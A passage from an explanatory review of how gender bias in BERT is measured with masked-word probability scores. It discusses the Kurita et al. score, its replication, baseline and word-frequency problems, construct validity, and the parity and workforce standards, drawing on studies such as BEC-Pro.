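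The test also lacks a comparison with male pronouns. Sports reports, for example, might mention many people in a few lines and so make "neither" more likely for "he" as well as "she". The correlation would then come mainly from the difficulty of the passages rather than from gender. It would support the paper's interpretation only if it were clearly stronger for female pronouns than for male ones.

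The topic scores are rather noisy. The third topic begins with "married", "son", "died", "wife" and "daughter", so the template produces sentences such as "women are interested in died". Another begins with "kruse", "moved", "amy", "esme" and "time", which look like words from one or two articles. Such noise usually weakens a correlation, so the true correlation might be stronger than 0.207, but it's hard to tell with this design.

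Later researchers tested the link between association scores and the behaviour of fine-tuned models much more thoroughly.

### Job titles, skills and traits

In the third experiment, Kurita and colleagues counted the attributes that had a higher increased log probability score with "he" than with "she":

| Attributes | Source | Template | Leaning male |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-paid jobs | The 1,000 best-paid of 6,882 salary records from Montgomery County, Maryland | "TARGET is ATTRIBUTE" | 88.5% |
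| Positive traits | 234 adjectives | "TARGET is ATTRIBUTE" | 80.0% |
| Negative traits | 292 adjectives | "TARGET is ATTRIBUTE" | 78.9% |
| Skills | 17,649 technology skills from O\*NET, a database of occupations | "TARGET can do ATTRIBUTE" | 84.0% |

Kurita et al. wrote that the results "prove that BERT expresses strong preferences for male pronouns" and raise concerns about using it to filter résumés. The figure for high-paid jobs is the most striking, but to show that BERT associates prestige with men, they would have needed to test low-paid jobs too. If 88% of those also leaned male, the result would have nothing to do with pay. They could have used the other 5,882 records in the same file for comparison. The skills results have the same problem, because the list covers only technology and there is no comparison list of, say, caring or teaching skills.

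Comparing the positive and negative traits gives evidence against one specific stereotype, that men have better traits than women. If BERT had learned this stereotype, positive traits should lean male more often than negative ones. BERT associated "he" with about four fifths of the adjectives in each list, and the two shares differed by only 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points for lists of this length.

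The percentages behind this general male lean depend heavily on the baseline used as the zero point. For the traits, the baseline is the odds of "he" against "she" in "[MASK] is [MASK]", a sentence with almost no content, in which the first word could just as well be "it" or "this". If BERT gave "he" slightly lower odds there than in sentences with an actual adjective, most adjectives would have a positive score even if none of them was especially masculine. The effect sizes in the first experiment don't depend on the zero point.

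Job titles leaned male more often than adjectives did, by about nine points, although both used the same template. This difference is too large to be chance if the thousand records are independent, but they are records of employees, so the same title may appear many times. Job titles also tend to be longer than adjectives, so they need more masks, which can change the prior. Because they are nouns, the template produces ungrammatical sentences such as "he is engineer". Any of these could contribute to the difference, along with a real association between men and well-paid work.

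In the third experiment's templates, most attributes raised the odds of "he" relative to the same sentence with the attribute masked. To show that BERT associates particular jobs with men, a tester has to compare the jobs with one another.

### The replication

Husse and Spitz tested the score on the same version of BERT. They repeated three of the five categories from the first experiment, leaving out mathematics and science, and added others, including a test of gender and occupations from Tan and Celis. They did not repeat the pronoun experiment or the counts of jobs, skills and traits.

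They used three versions of each list of target words. The simplified version contained the few words that Kurita and colleagues had used, such as "he", "girls", "black" and "flower". The full version contained the original names or species, and the reduced version kept only those that are in BERT's vocabulary. An asterisk again means p < 0.01:

| Test | Kurita and colleagues | Simplified | Reduced | Full |
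|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers v. insects | 0.87* | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| European American v. African American | 0.89* | 0.91* | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Male v. female, career v. family | 1.13* | 0.54 | 1.00* | 1.00* |
| Male v. female, occupations | not tested | 0.99* | 0.92* | 0.95* |

With the simplified words, only the racial effect came out as before. The effects for flowers and for career and family fell by about half and were no longer significant.

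Part of this is due to a change in the procedure. The original lists of pleasant and unpleasant words contain many nouns, which produce sentences such as "the spider is love". Husse and Spitz converted the nouns to adjectives, as in "the spider is lovable", which was proposed in a comment in Kurita and colleagues' code. Kurita and colleagues had published results only for the nouns. When Husse and Spitz went back to the nouns, the effect for flowers and insects rose to 0.63 and was significant, which partially replicates the original result with a smaller effect. It's odd that better grammar weakened the effect, since the argument for the simplified target words was that bad grammar made the scores unreliable.

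Going back to the nouns did not restore the result for career and family. Husse and Spitz point out that the simplified lists have only three words for each gender, fewer than the eight they consider the minimum for representing a concept. With eight male and eight female first names, the effect was 1.00. With eight gender terms on each side, including "man", "brother", "woman" and "sister", it was 0.38 and not significant. Three ways of representing "male" and "female" thus gave effects of 0.38, 0.54 and 1.00 on the same career and family words.

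The flower and insect test is an even more serious problem for the method. Caliskan and colleagues included it as a sanity check because hardly anyone disputes that people find flowers more pleasant than insects. With 25 flowers and 25 insects, the new score had an effect size of 0.09, which is close to zero. Cosine similarity, applied to BERT's word vectors for the same flowers and insects, gave 1.08. Husse and Spitz add up the probabilities within each list, so common words such as "fly" and "rose" may have outweighed rarer ones such as "locust" and "hyacinth". Averaging the words' separate scores might have given a different result.

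Husse and Spitz also reject grammar as a reason for simplifying the lists, since "This tulip is nice" is as grammatical as "This flower is nice". Rarity seems to explain the low probabilities better than grammar does. Husse and Spitz recommend cosine measures where possible, and otherwise the reduced lists rather than the simplified ones.

### Why the occupation result is stronger

The occupation result was much more robust. The test compares 20 jobs such as driver, mechanic, lawyer and carpenter with 20 such as nurse, secretary, librarian and hairdresser. The effect was significant with all four word sets, at 0.99 with the six simplified words, 0.92 with the names in BERT's vocabulary, 0.95 with all the names and 0.87 with the eight gender terms. Since the test reshuffles 40 occupations, effects of this size would be significant even if each occupation counted only once. Husse and Spitz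 also found significant effects in BERT with all three of their cosine methods, ranging from 0.40 to 1.03.

It is fairly safe to conclude that this version of BERT associated the first group of jobs with men more than the second, and that the new score detects this whichever gender words the tester picks. But the result compares the average of 20 jobs with the average of 20 others, so it doesn't establish that the score for any single job is reliable, or that a score of zero means neutrality.

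### Natural sentences and undefined scores

Templates are artificial, so Husse and Spitz also tried Reddit comments from 2014. The new score needs sentences that contain both a target word and an attribute, such as a name and an occupation. They kept comments in which the two were at most 18 words apart.

This worked for only three of the eight tests. In the others, rare words with tiny probabilities made the scores undefined. The three Reddit scores were 0.20 for flowers and insects (compared with 0.09 in templates), 0.26 for mental and physical illness (the same as in templates), and 0.00 for respectful and disrespectful terms for disability (compared with 0.49). There was no Reddit score for race, for career and family, or for occupations, so there is no natural-text score for the result that held up best in templates.

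The cosine methods did produce results for occupations on Reddit. One of them is the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which Wei Guo and Aylin Caliskan proposed in 2021. It draws many samples of sentences, computes an effect size for each sample and combines them into a weighted average. In BERT, all three methods found a smaller effect on Reddit than in templates:

| Cosine method, occupation test on BERT | Templates | Reddit |
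|---|---|---|
| SEAT with word vectors | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| CEAT | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| SEAT with sentence vectors | 0.48 | 0.29 |

That is expected, because the other words in a real comment also influence the vector. Across all their tests, Husse and Spitz found that templates tended to give larger effects but Reddit gave more significant ones. They suggest that real text contains nuances that reveal subtler biases. Sample size may be a simpler explanation, because they used up to 1,000 comments per word, and a large sample can make a small effect significant.

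Undefined scores also affect the comparison between probabilities and cosine similarity. Husse and Spitz put the new score into CEAT's sampling procedure to compare the two on equal terms, and cosine similarity gave more significant results. They concluded that the new score is unstable and works only with simplified lists. But an avoidable flaw in the computation left 8 of the 18 probability-based scores undefined, and an undefined score can't be significant. Where both measures had values, cosine similarity usually gave the larger effect. For occupations with the simplified words, the effect was 1.00 with cosine similarity and 0.25 with probabilities.

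### Do the methods agree with each other?

Husse and Spitz computed the correlations between the methods' scores across their eight tests. If the methods measured the same thing, tests with high scores on one should have high scores on the others. In BERT, the new score had a correlation of 0.23 with SEAT on sentence vectors, −0.14 with SEAT on word vectors and −0.12 with CEAT. All three are close to zero, and with eight data points even a moderate correlation would be hard to distinguish from chance.

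They also computed the correlations for significant scores only, and these are much higher, at 0.77 with SEAT on sentence vectors and 0.73 with CEAT. Both figures are based on only three tests: career and family, disability, and occupations. Recomputing them from the published scores for these tests gives the same values. Three points can easily line up by chance, so this is very little evidence of agreement.

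The cosine methods, which Husse and Spitz consider more robust, also disagree with each other in BERT. The two versions of SEAT, which differ only in the vector they use, had a correlation of −0.44 across the eight tests, although SEAT on word vectors had a correlation of 0.62 with CEAT, which also uses word vectors. There is no agreed measurement of BERT's bias to check any of these methods against, so the new score's disagreement with the older methods can't show that the new score is wrong.

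## What must be true for the probability gap to mean bias?

The log probability bias score compares four probabilities. To read it as a measure of gender bias, a tester has to assume that the masked sentence is a neutral baseline, that "he" and "she" stand for men and women, that common words get no advantage, and that the result reflects more than the phrasing of one sentence. All four assumptions are open to objections, and how much each objection matters depends on what the tester wants to claim.

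### The masked sentence as a baseline

Kurita and colleagues describe the prior as the probability of "he" "given the sentence structure and no other evidence". Some correction of this kind is reasonable, because a template can favour one answer before it has any content. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024), a study of factual knowledge in language models, measured this effect by replacing the subject with meaningless tokens. For one type of fact, the answer "science" had an average probability of 8.30% across all templates but 52.79% in "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements." Without a baseline, a tester could mistake this effect of the template for the model's knowledge about the subject.

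In "[MASK] is a [MASK]", the template used to measure the prior, the second mask can stand for many things besides a job, as in "It is a village", "She is a widow" or "He is a Catholic". The prior odds of "he" against "she" therefore depend on all the ways the training text describes people, including by family role, nationality and religion. If "she is a" is often followed by "mother" or "girl", for example, the prior for "she" will be relatively high, and jobs in general will look more male by comparison. An effect like this could have contributed to the 2019 finding that most job titles leaned male.

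The masked sentence is also an unusual input for BERT. BERT was trained to recover about 15% of the tokens in a passage, usually with most of the rest visible. The masked template has two of its four words masked and no surrounding text. BERT's training included few inputs like this, so there is little reason to trust the probabilities it produces here as an average over possible continuations.

The baseline can reverse the result for a single job, as it did for "clerk" in the earlier example. If a model gives "he" a probability of 0.40 and "she" 0.30 with the job visible, against priors of 0.30 and 0.15, the job scores −0.41, which counts as female, although "he" is still the more likely pronoun. For predicting what the model will write, the probabilities with the job visible are the relevant measure, because the bias score shows only how the job changes them.

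The correction can also hide a bias completely. If a model gave "he" six times the probability of "she" in every sentence, whether or not it mentioned a job, every occupation would score zero. But when choosing between the two pronouns, the model would still use "he" for six out of seven workers.

An alternative is to compare each job with the average job. The tester computes the log odds $L(a)$ for every occupation on a list of $n$ jobs and subtracts the mean:

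$$B_{\text{avg}}(a) = L(a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} L(c)$$

Using the mean log odds across occupations as the baseline requires no sentence with two masks, and every sentence used to calculate the mean contains a real job. In the earlier invented example with four occupations (programmer, clerk, librarian and nurse), the mean is −0.07. "Clerk" then scores 0.48, compared with 0.41 without correction and −0.29 with the masked sentence as the baseline. All three methods rank the four jobs in the same order.

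Using the average job as the baseline makes each score depend on the list, so "clerk" would look more female on a list full of building trades. The scores also add up to zero by construction, so the test can never show that a model associates work in general with men. The average job still seems the better baseline for comparing jobs with one another, because it is at least clear what it averages.

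In *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (2023), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues examined 90 bias tests from 77 papers and found that 35 of them compare the probabilities of group words in sentences about different topics. Some tests use raw probabilities, which don't account for the fact that male pronouns may be more likely in certain grammatical contexts. Others adjust the probabilities, as Kurita and colleagues do, but this risks moving the test further from how people actually use language. Few of the papers discuss the consequences of this choice.

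### Pronouns as stand-ins for gender

"He" and "she" are convenient target words because both are common single tokens that fit the template. But "he" doesn't always refer to a man. Writers long used "he" and "his" for people of unknown gender, as in "a lawyer must know his client", and BERT's training text probably contains some of this. If the habit were equally common for all jobs and for the masked sentence, correcting for the prior would remove its effect. It may be more common in some kinds of text, though, so a high male score for "lawyer" could partly reflect legal style.

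This objection is weaker for the template than for other sentences, because "he is a lawyer" normally describes a particular person. The generic "he" is more natural in sentences such as "If a lawyer makes a mistake, he must report it." One could also argue that the generic "he" is itself a form of gender bias and that a test should detect it.

Leaving out "they" is harder to defend, because the score then can't measure a shift towards neutral language. If developers retrained a model so that half the probability of "he" and half the probability of "she" went to neutral words, the ratio of the two pronouns would stay the same, and so would the score. Adding "they" is difficult, though, because "they is a programmer" is ungrammatical, and changing the verb also changes the prior.

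Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that most of the gender tests in their survey cover only two genders, and that more than half of these come with no mention that others exist. Test designers almost always describe "he" and "she" as male and female pronouns, although many non-binary people use them too. The survey also found that 71% of all the tests have no stated reason for their choice of group words, and 20% have no list of the words.

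Other word pairs can also differ in more than gender. "Girl" often refers to a grown woman, while "boy" is less often used for a grown man. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues praise a later test that dropped "this girl" and "this boy" for this reason. Kurita and colleagues include "boys" and "girls" among their six target words. In the replication by Husse and Spitz, the effect for career and family depended heavily on the gender words, whereas the effect for occupations hardly changed. A result for "he" and "she" alone is therefore best reported as a result about those two words. It can be reported as a result about men and women if names and nouns produce the same pattern.

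### Word frequency

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Unmasking the Mask*, argue that tests based on masked words confuse bias with word frequency. They counted words in a 3-billion-token collection of Wikipedia articles and books, similar to BERT's training text. The eight most frequent gender words were, in order, "he", "his", "her", "she", "men", "woman", "him" and "women". The male words had a mean rank of 3.75 and the female words 5.25. In all nine categories they checked, from race to disability, words for the advantaged group were more common on average.

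To test the effect of word frequency alone, they masked every word in the CrowS-Pairs sentence pairs. With no content to work with, a model should score the stereotyping sentence higher in about half of the pairs. RoBERTa did so in 65% of the pairs with a stereotype about an advantaged group but in only 37% of those about a disadvantaged group. The figures for BERT were 54% and 47%. This is probably because the sentence with the more common group word tends to score higher. The test doesn't show how much frequency distorts CrowS-Pairs itself, because the benchmark's own method leaves the group words visible and never predicts them.

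Kaneko and Bollegala propose All Unmasked Likelihood (AUL) instead, which leaves every token visible:

$$\text{AUL}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|} \ln P(w_i \mid S)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of tokens in sentence $S$, and $w_i$ is the token at position $i$. The model can see the words it has to predict, but a model like BERT loses some information about them when it compresses its input. It recovered 83% of the tokens in CrowS-Pairs, and 70% when Kaneko and Bollegala shuffled the words, so the measure depends on whether the sentence makes sense.

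BERT scored the stereotyping sentence higher in 57.6% of the gender pairs with the original CrowS-Pairs method and 53.1% with AUL. For ALBERT, a more compact variant of BERT, the figure fell from 56.1% to 48.5%, below the supposedly neutral 50%. Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that the older measures overestimate bias. A lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, but they also report that AUL agrees better with human annotators on which pairs express a bias.

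They did not run these experiments on the log probability bias score, which partly corrects for the problem. If the higher frequency of "he" triples its odds against "she" both with the job visible and with it masked, the factor of three cancels. The correction is incomplete if frequency matters more when the model has less context. For example, if it triples the odds in the masked sentence but only doubles them when the job is visible, a job with no gender association would score $\ln(2/3) = -0.41$. If every job's score shifted by the same amount, their order would not change, but the number of jobs on each side of zero would be wrong.

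AUL may not do better on short templates. In "He is a programmer", it averages over all four words, including "He", so the frequency of "He" could still affect the result, and there is no prior to subtract.

The frequency of the job title may matter too. If a title such as "farrier" is rare in the training text, it may give the model little more information than a mask would. Its score would then be close to zero because the model lacks evidence, but the result would look the same as neutrality. Pikuliak and colleagues found a different effect of attribute frequency in the gender sentences of StereoSet, where the model has to predict the attribute. RoBERTa's preference for the stereotypical word over its alternative correlated at 0.41 with how much more common that word is in Google Books.

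### Associations and habits of phrasing

Even if the baseline and the pronouns were perfect, a high score for "programmer" could arise because the model associates programming with men across many contexts, or just because the phrase "he is a programmer" may be common in its training data.

Pikuliak and colleagues give reasons to take the second explanation seriously. They negated gender sentences from CrowS-Pairs, so that a pair such as "Women are weak" and "Men are weak" became "Women aren't weak" and "Men aren't weak". If RoBERTa's preferences reflected a belief that women are weak, negation should have reversed them. But the average preference for the sentence about women was 0.32 before negation and 0.28 after. Both averages have wide margins of error, so they are weak evidence of any preference. The correlation between the original and negated scores is better evidence for the second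 explanation. It was 0.87, so the pairs kept much the same scores even when their meaning was reversed.

The StereoSet results were similar. When Pikuliak and colleagues swapped the genders, the new scores correlated at 0.95 with the old ones. Of the sentences in which RoBERTa had preferred the stereotypical word, 39% showed an even stronger preference for it after the swap. Pikuliak and colleagues also noticed that the results for some Slovak sentences often flipped when they changed the tense from present to past. They conclude that language models lack consistent beliefs, and they recommend testing for bias in finished applications until word-filling tests are more reliable.

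They did not test Kurita and colleagues' templates, but cite them as an example of a method that already varies both the group and the attribute, as they recommend. A single score does this only partly, because it compares "programmer" with a blank. Comparing "programmer" with "nurse" comes much closer to a proper control.

The negation result counts against the claim that a model believes women are weak, but not against the claim that it associates the two words, since words also occur together in sentences that deny a stereotype. A tester could apply the same check to occupations by adding the template "[MASK] is not a programmer". The score should stay roughly the same if it measures an association, and change sign if it measures a belief about who is a programmer. BERT would be a poor subject for this test, though, because models of its size handle negation badly.

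*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research on language models, describes a mistake it calls bias reification. A model reproduces stereotypes from its training data, and researchers interpret them as stable traits or values of the model.

The problem persists in recent models. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose an answer in a task about a stereotype and explain the choice. Three language models then judged whether each explanation supported the stereotype. In 34.2% of 7,959 usable responses, the choice and the explanation differed in whether they supported the stereotype. Gan and colleagues treat neither as the model's true position. A forced choice between two options, like a forced prediction at one masked position, may show little about what a model produces when it can write a longer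 answer.

### What the score is meant to measure

These objections are hard to settle without saying what the score is supposed to measure. Social scientists use the word "construct" for a quantity, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status, that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. The procedure that turns those observations into a number is called an operationalisation. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas to research on fairness in computer systems. One of its examples is the use of income to measure socioeconomic status. A wealthy artist with a low income would get too low a value, even if the income figure were exactly right. The log probability bias score is also an operationalisation, and it can compare probabilities accurately without measuring gender bias well.

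The complaint that researchers leave "bias" undefined goes back to a 2020 survey of 146 papers by Blodgett and colleagues. They found that researchers used "racial bias" for word vectors that place African American names near unpleasant words, for sentiment systems that react differently to different names, and for filters that rate African American English as more offensive. The filters disadvantage people because of how they write, while the other two concern how people appear in text. Of the papers surveyed, 16% gave a vague motivation or none, and 32% had no apparent ethical motivation, often focusing on system performance instead. Blodgett and colleagues list both allocational harm and stereotyping as motives of Kurita et al. (2019), but they classify its measurement technique under stereotyping alone.

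Three years later, the survey by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that 11% of the tests were unclear about which bias they measured and 22% about how a good model should behave. Their main example is a test of ethnic bias with the sentence "People who came from [MASK] are pirates". It is hard to say how an unbiased model should complete this sentence. It could give every country the same probability, or leave each country's probability where it was before "pirates" appeared, but in either case it would have to ignore that Austria has no coast. Or it could keep the gap between Somalia and Austria the same for "pirates" as for "seamen", which would let Somalia remain the more likely answer.

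Someone testing occupations faces the same choice. The ideal could be equal probabilities for "he" and "she", no change from the masked sentence, the same odds for every job, or agreement with the actual shares of men and women in each job. Kurita and colleagues use "no change from the masked sentence" as the zero point of their formula, but they do not argue that a good model should behave this way.

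Orgad and Belinkov (2022) argue in *Choose Your Lenses* that every combination of a dataset and a metric amounts to a different definition of gender bias. Researchers also disagree about how to classify the measures. Orgad and Belinkov call the probability gap between "he" and "she" extrinsic because it uses a model's predictions instead of its internal vectors, while others reserve that term for measures of bias in systems that perform a task.

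Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, reply that researchers can make progress without an agreed definition, just as psychologists have learned a lot about intelligence without one. They also defend measures of a model's internal biases because these can help explain harmful behaviour and suggest what the model might do in a new application, although someone must still check whether it does. This is reasonable as long as researchers state what they mean by bias, as van der Wal and colleagues ask them to. But scores on different bias tests often don't correlate with one another. Scores on different intelligence tests tend to, and this is a large part of the case for thinking that those tests measure something in common.

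### What would count as evidence

Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement means what its users take it to mean. It differs from reliability, which is the extent to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. A fixed copy of BERT returns the same probabilities every time a tester enters the same sentence, so the score is almost perfectly reliable in this narrow sense, but that doesn't show that it is valid.

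Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity and stress that it is always a matter of degree. Applied to the template test, they would look roughly like this:

| Aspect | Evidence that the score measures gender stereotypes about jobs |
|---|---|
| Face validity | The results look plausible, with "mechanic" more male than "nurse" |
| Content validity | The gender words, jobs and sentences cover what the tester means by a stereotype, and little else |
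| Convergent validity | The scores agree with other, validated measures of the same stereotypes |
| Discriminant validity | The scores do not mainly follow something else, such as word frequency or the length of job titles |
| Predictive validity | The scores predict related behaviour that did not enter the calculation |
| Hypothesis validity | The scores support well-founded expectations, for example that training on more stereotyped text raises them |
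| Consequential validity | Using the scores to choose or change models has acceptable effects |

For occupations, the score has reasonable face validity, since the replication separated stereotypically male jobs from stereotypically female ones with every set of gender words. Discriminant validity is easy to check, because a tester only has to correlate the scores with the frequency and token count of the job titles. Convergent validity is harder to check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that each measurement has its own errors, for example from confusing phrasing, but measurements of one construct should share a signal and so correlate more with each other than with measurements of other constructs. However, bias research has no validated measure to start from, and two tests can also agree because they share a flaw.

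Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, had no standard to check tests against, so they compared many tests with each other. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in the same order. For bias, the correlations varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. Results for gender and race from the same benchmark agreed more closely than results for gender from different benchmarks. If all of these benchmarks measured a single thing called gender bias, the gender results should have agreed more closely. A test's design evidently has a large influence on its results.

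Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ, a bias benchmark, seems to measure reasoning ability rather than bias. BBQ asks questions about ambiguous situations. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong, and the correct answer is that one can't tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

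Desai and colleagues point out that bias may have several dimensions that need not correlate, so weak correlations don't prove that the tests are bad. A model could associate programming with men, for instance, and still answer questions about John and Maria correctly. If bias does have several dimensions, a template score is evidence about only one of them, and a tester shouldn't present it as the amount of gender bias in a model.

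Comparing the size of scores between models is also risky. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained static word vectors of different lengths on the same sample of Wikipedia. The average gender bias of job titles, measured with cosine similarity, fell towards zero as the vectors got longer. The ranking of the jobs was fairly stable for vectors with at least 128 numbers. BERT's probabilities behave differently from cosines, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but a difference in score size between two models could still come from their design.

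Predictive validity looks like the most useful test, but the behaviour to predict is hard to measure. Orgad and Belinkov trained a RoBERTa classifier to predict people's occupations from their biographies. For each occupation, they computed the gap in precision (the share of predictions that were correct) between women and men. They correlated these gaps with the share of women in the training data for each occupation. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set and −0.89 on a test set with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. A template score that predicted the gaps well on one test set could therefore get their direction wrong on the other. Anyone who claims that the score predicts bias has to specify the task, the measure and the test data.

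## Should the scores be compared with equality or with who does the jobs?

A tester who finds that a model prefers "she" for nurses still has to decide what the model ought to prefer. By the parity standard, a fair model is indifferent between "he" and "she" for every job. By the workforce standard, its probabilities mirror the share of women among the people who do the job. Write $L(a)$ for the log odds of "he" against "she" with the job visible, and $w(a)$ for the share of women in the job:

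$$\text{parity: } L(a)=0 \qquad\qquad \text{workforce: } L(a)=\ln\frac{1-w(a)}{w(a)}$$

If 90% of the workers in a job are women, the workforce standard requires log odds of −2.20. A model with log odds of −1 is too female for this job by the parity standard and too male by the workforce standard.

Neither formula contains the prior, so a tester who compares a model with either standard should use the visible probabilities. The log probability bias score is reliable only for comparing jobs with one another.

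### What each standard permits

Equality is the usual choice in research. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark suite, treats a model as free of bias in representation if it mentions each social group equally often. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 reward a model for treating all groups the same. They think convenience is part of the reason, since a tester only has to swap the group and check whether the output changes.

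A model can meet the parity standard without reflecting the facts. When Wang and colleagues added instructions to be unbiased, models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation began to answer that neither gender was. Anyone using such a model to study unequal access to jobs would get wrong answers, and the people affected by the inequality would be most likely to suffer from them.

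The workforce standard permits a model to write "he" for almost every carpenter. This could harm women who are carpenters or want to be, and similarly men in nursing. The shares of women and men in each job may also reflect past discrimination, which a hiring system could repeat. Bartl and colleagues warn that an association between gender and jobs may lead to allocational harm in hiring even if it matches the real workforce.

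The right standard seems to depend on the task. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist built from 19 real-world statistics. Its objective questions test whether a model knows the statistics, and its subjective ones test whether the model wrongly applies them to individuals. By this division, a model should use the workforce figure when asked what share of engineers are women, but not when assessing one engineer's application. Huang and colleagues also prove that their measures of factuality and fairness trade off, so a model can't maximise both on the same question.

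A sentence such as "[MASK] is a nurse" doesn't belong clearly to either type. Wang and colleagues call tests like this correlation benchmarks, because the prompt leaves open whether the output should show the world as it is or as it should be. More than half of the benchmarks they reviewed are of this type. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) faced the same question in *Bias Out-of-the-Box* when they compared GPT-2's completions with US labour statistics. GPT-2 reproduced the real imbalance for most jobs, and tended towards parity where it departed from the statistics. Whether that was good depended on whether models should reflect existing inequalities or correct them.

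A model can also have accurate probabilities and still misrepresent the workforce. If a job is 60% female and the model gives "she" a probability of 60%, a program that always picks the likelier pronoun will call every worker "she". *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found this kind of exaggeration in more than 1.5 million worker profiles from four models, covering 41 occupations. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, and GPT-4 did so for 99% of workers. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender in the profiles was the opposite of the real one.

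A simple count of matches can be misleading too. Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, scored ten models by both standards, using statistics from France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their normative score is the percentage of jobs for which the model gives each gender between 45% and 55%. Their descriptive score is the percentage for which the model agrees with official statistics on whether the job is mostly female, mostly male or balanced. On the US data, BERT had a descriptive score of 43.3% and the base version of RoBERTa 42.8%. But RoBERTa was right only about mostly female jobs, which suggests that it leaned female for almost every job. The two French models were right only about mostly male jobs. A correlation across jobs would have exposed this, because a model that gives the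 same answer for every job can't follow the differences between them.

### BEC-Pro and the US workforce

Bartl and colleagues designed a test around the workforce comparison in 2020. Their Bias Evaluation Corpus with Professions (BEC-Pro) uses 60 professions from 2019 US labour statistics, in three groups of 20. Women held 88.3% to 98.7% of the jobs in the first group, 0.7% to 3.3% in the second and 48.5% to 53.3% in the third. Each profession appears in five templates with 18 gendered phrases, such as "he" and "my mother", which makes 5,400 English sentences:

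- [person] is a [profession].
- [person] works as a [profession].
- [person] applied for the position of [profession].
- [person], the [profession], had a good day at work.
- [person] wants to become a [profession].

The corpus also has a German half, on which the method failed. For the English half, Bartl and colleagues used the base version of BERT to compute the increased log probability score for each sentence. Every mean in the table covers 900 sentences. The gap is the female score minus the male score, so a positive gap means a shift towards women. This is the reverse of the sign used for "he" and "she" above.

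| Jobs | Female words | Male words | Gap | Gap with balanced jobs as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female-dominated | 0.50 | −0.68 | 1.18 | 1.58 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Male-dominated | −0.83 | 0.16 | −0.99 | −0.59 |

The groups follow the same order as the workforce statistics. Bartl and colleagues were most interested in the balanced jobs, where the gap of −0.40 has no counterpart in the workforce. They concluded that BERT had also learned stereotypes that don't reflect real employment, and that the "default 'worker' is culturally seen as male". They considered this a representational harm because it makes the women in these jobs less visible.

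The −0.40 depends on the masked sentence being a good neutral point, which is doubtful. The last column avoids the problem by subtracting the balanced group's gap from all three. By this measure, female-dominated jobs are 1.58 from the balanced group and male-dominated jobs only 0.59. BERT therefore treated balanced jobs much more like men's jobs than like women's jobs. This supports the conclusion of Bartl and colleagues better than the −0.40 does, because a different baseline would move all three gaps together. (Job titles of different lengths have different priors, so the cancellation is only approximate.)

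The same numbers allow a rough check against the workforce standard. In the workforce, the log odds that a worker is a woman are at least $\ln(0.883/0.117) = 2.02$ in the female-dominated group and at most $\ln(0.033/0.967) = -3.38$ in the male-dominated group. A model that mirrored the workforce would therefore separate the two groups by at least 5.40, whereas BERT separated them by 2.17. BERT's associations were thus too weak by the workforce standard, although they were too strong by the parity standard. Most of the shortfall comes from the male-dominated jobs, which are at least 3.3 away from balanced ones in the workforce figures.

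Individual jobs didn't follow the workforce closely either. BERT had strong associations for "nurse", "secretary", "receptionist" and "housekeeper", but very weak ones for "dental hygienist" and "speech-language pathologist", which Touileb and colleagues list among the five most female-dominated occupations in the United States. A likely reason is that the training text mentions nurses and secretaries far more often. Bartl and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for some balanced jobs with negative male scores, such as "electrical assembler". The job title "taper" gave odd results because the word usually means narrowing towards a point.

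### Fine-tuning on gender-swapped text

Bartl and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias. They took the Wikipedia passages of the GAP dataset, swapped the gender of words and first names with a method called Counterfactual Data Substitution, and trained BERT further on the result. Afterwards they repeated the test:

| Jobs | Female words | Male words | Gap | Gap with balanced jobs as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
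| Female-dominated | 0.36 | −0.14 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Balanced | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Male-dominated | 0.13 | 0.21 | −0.08 | −0.21 |

The gap between the female-dominated and male-dominated groups fell by 73%, from 2.17 to 0.58. This is a clear success by the parity standard, but the model got worse by the workforce standard because its associations had already been too weak.

The choice of zero also affects which group of jobs appears to have improved more. With the masked sentence as zero, the gap shrank by 92% for male-dominated jobs and 58% for female-dominated ones. With balanced jobs as zero, it shrank by 64% and 77%, respectively.

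Most of the change came from female words, whose average scores rose above zero for male-dominated and balanced jobs. Scores for male words changed little except for female-dominated jobs. Bartl and colleagues suggest that the swapped text may have contained slightly more female names and pronouns than male ones. They did not test BERT in any application before or after fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show whether a résumé ranker built on the new model would treat women better.

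### When the groups really differ

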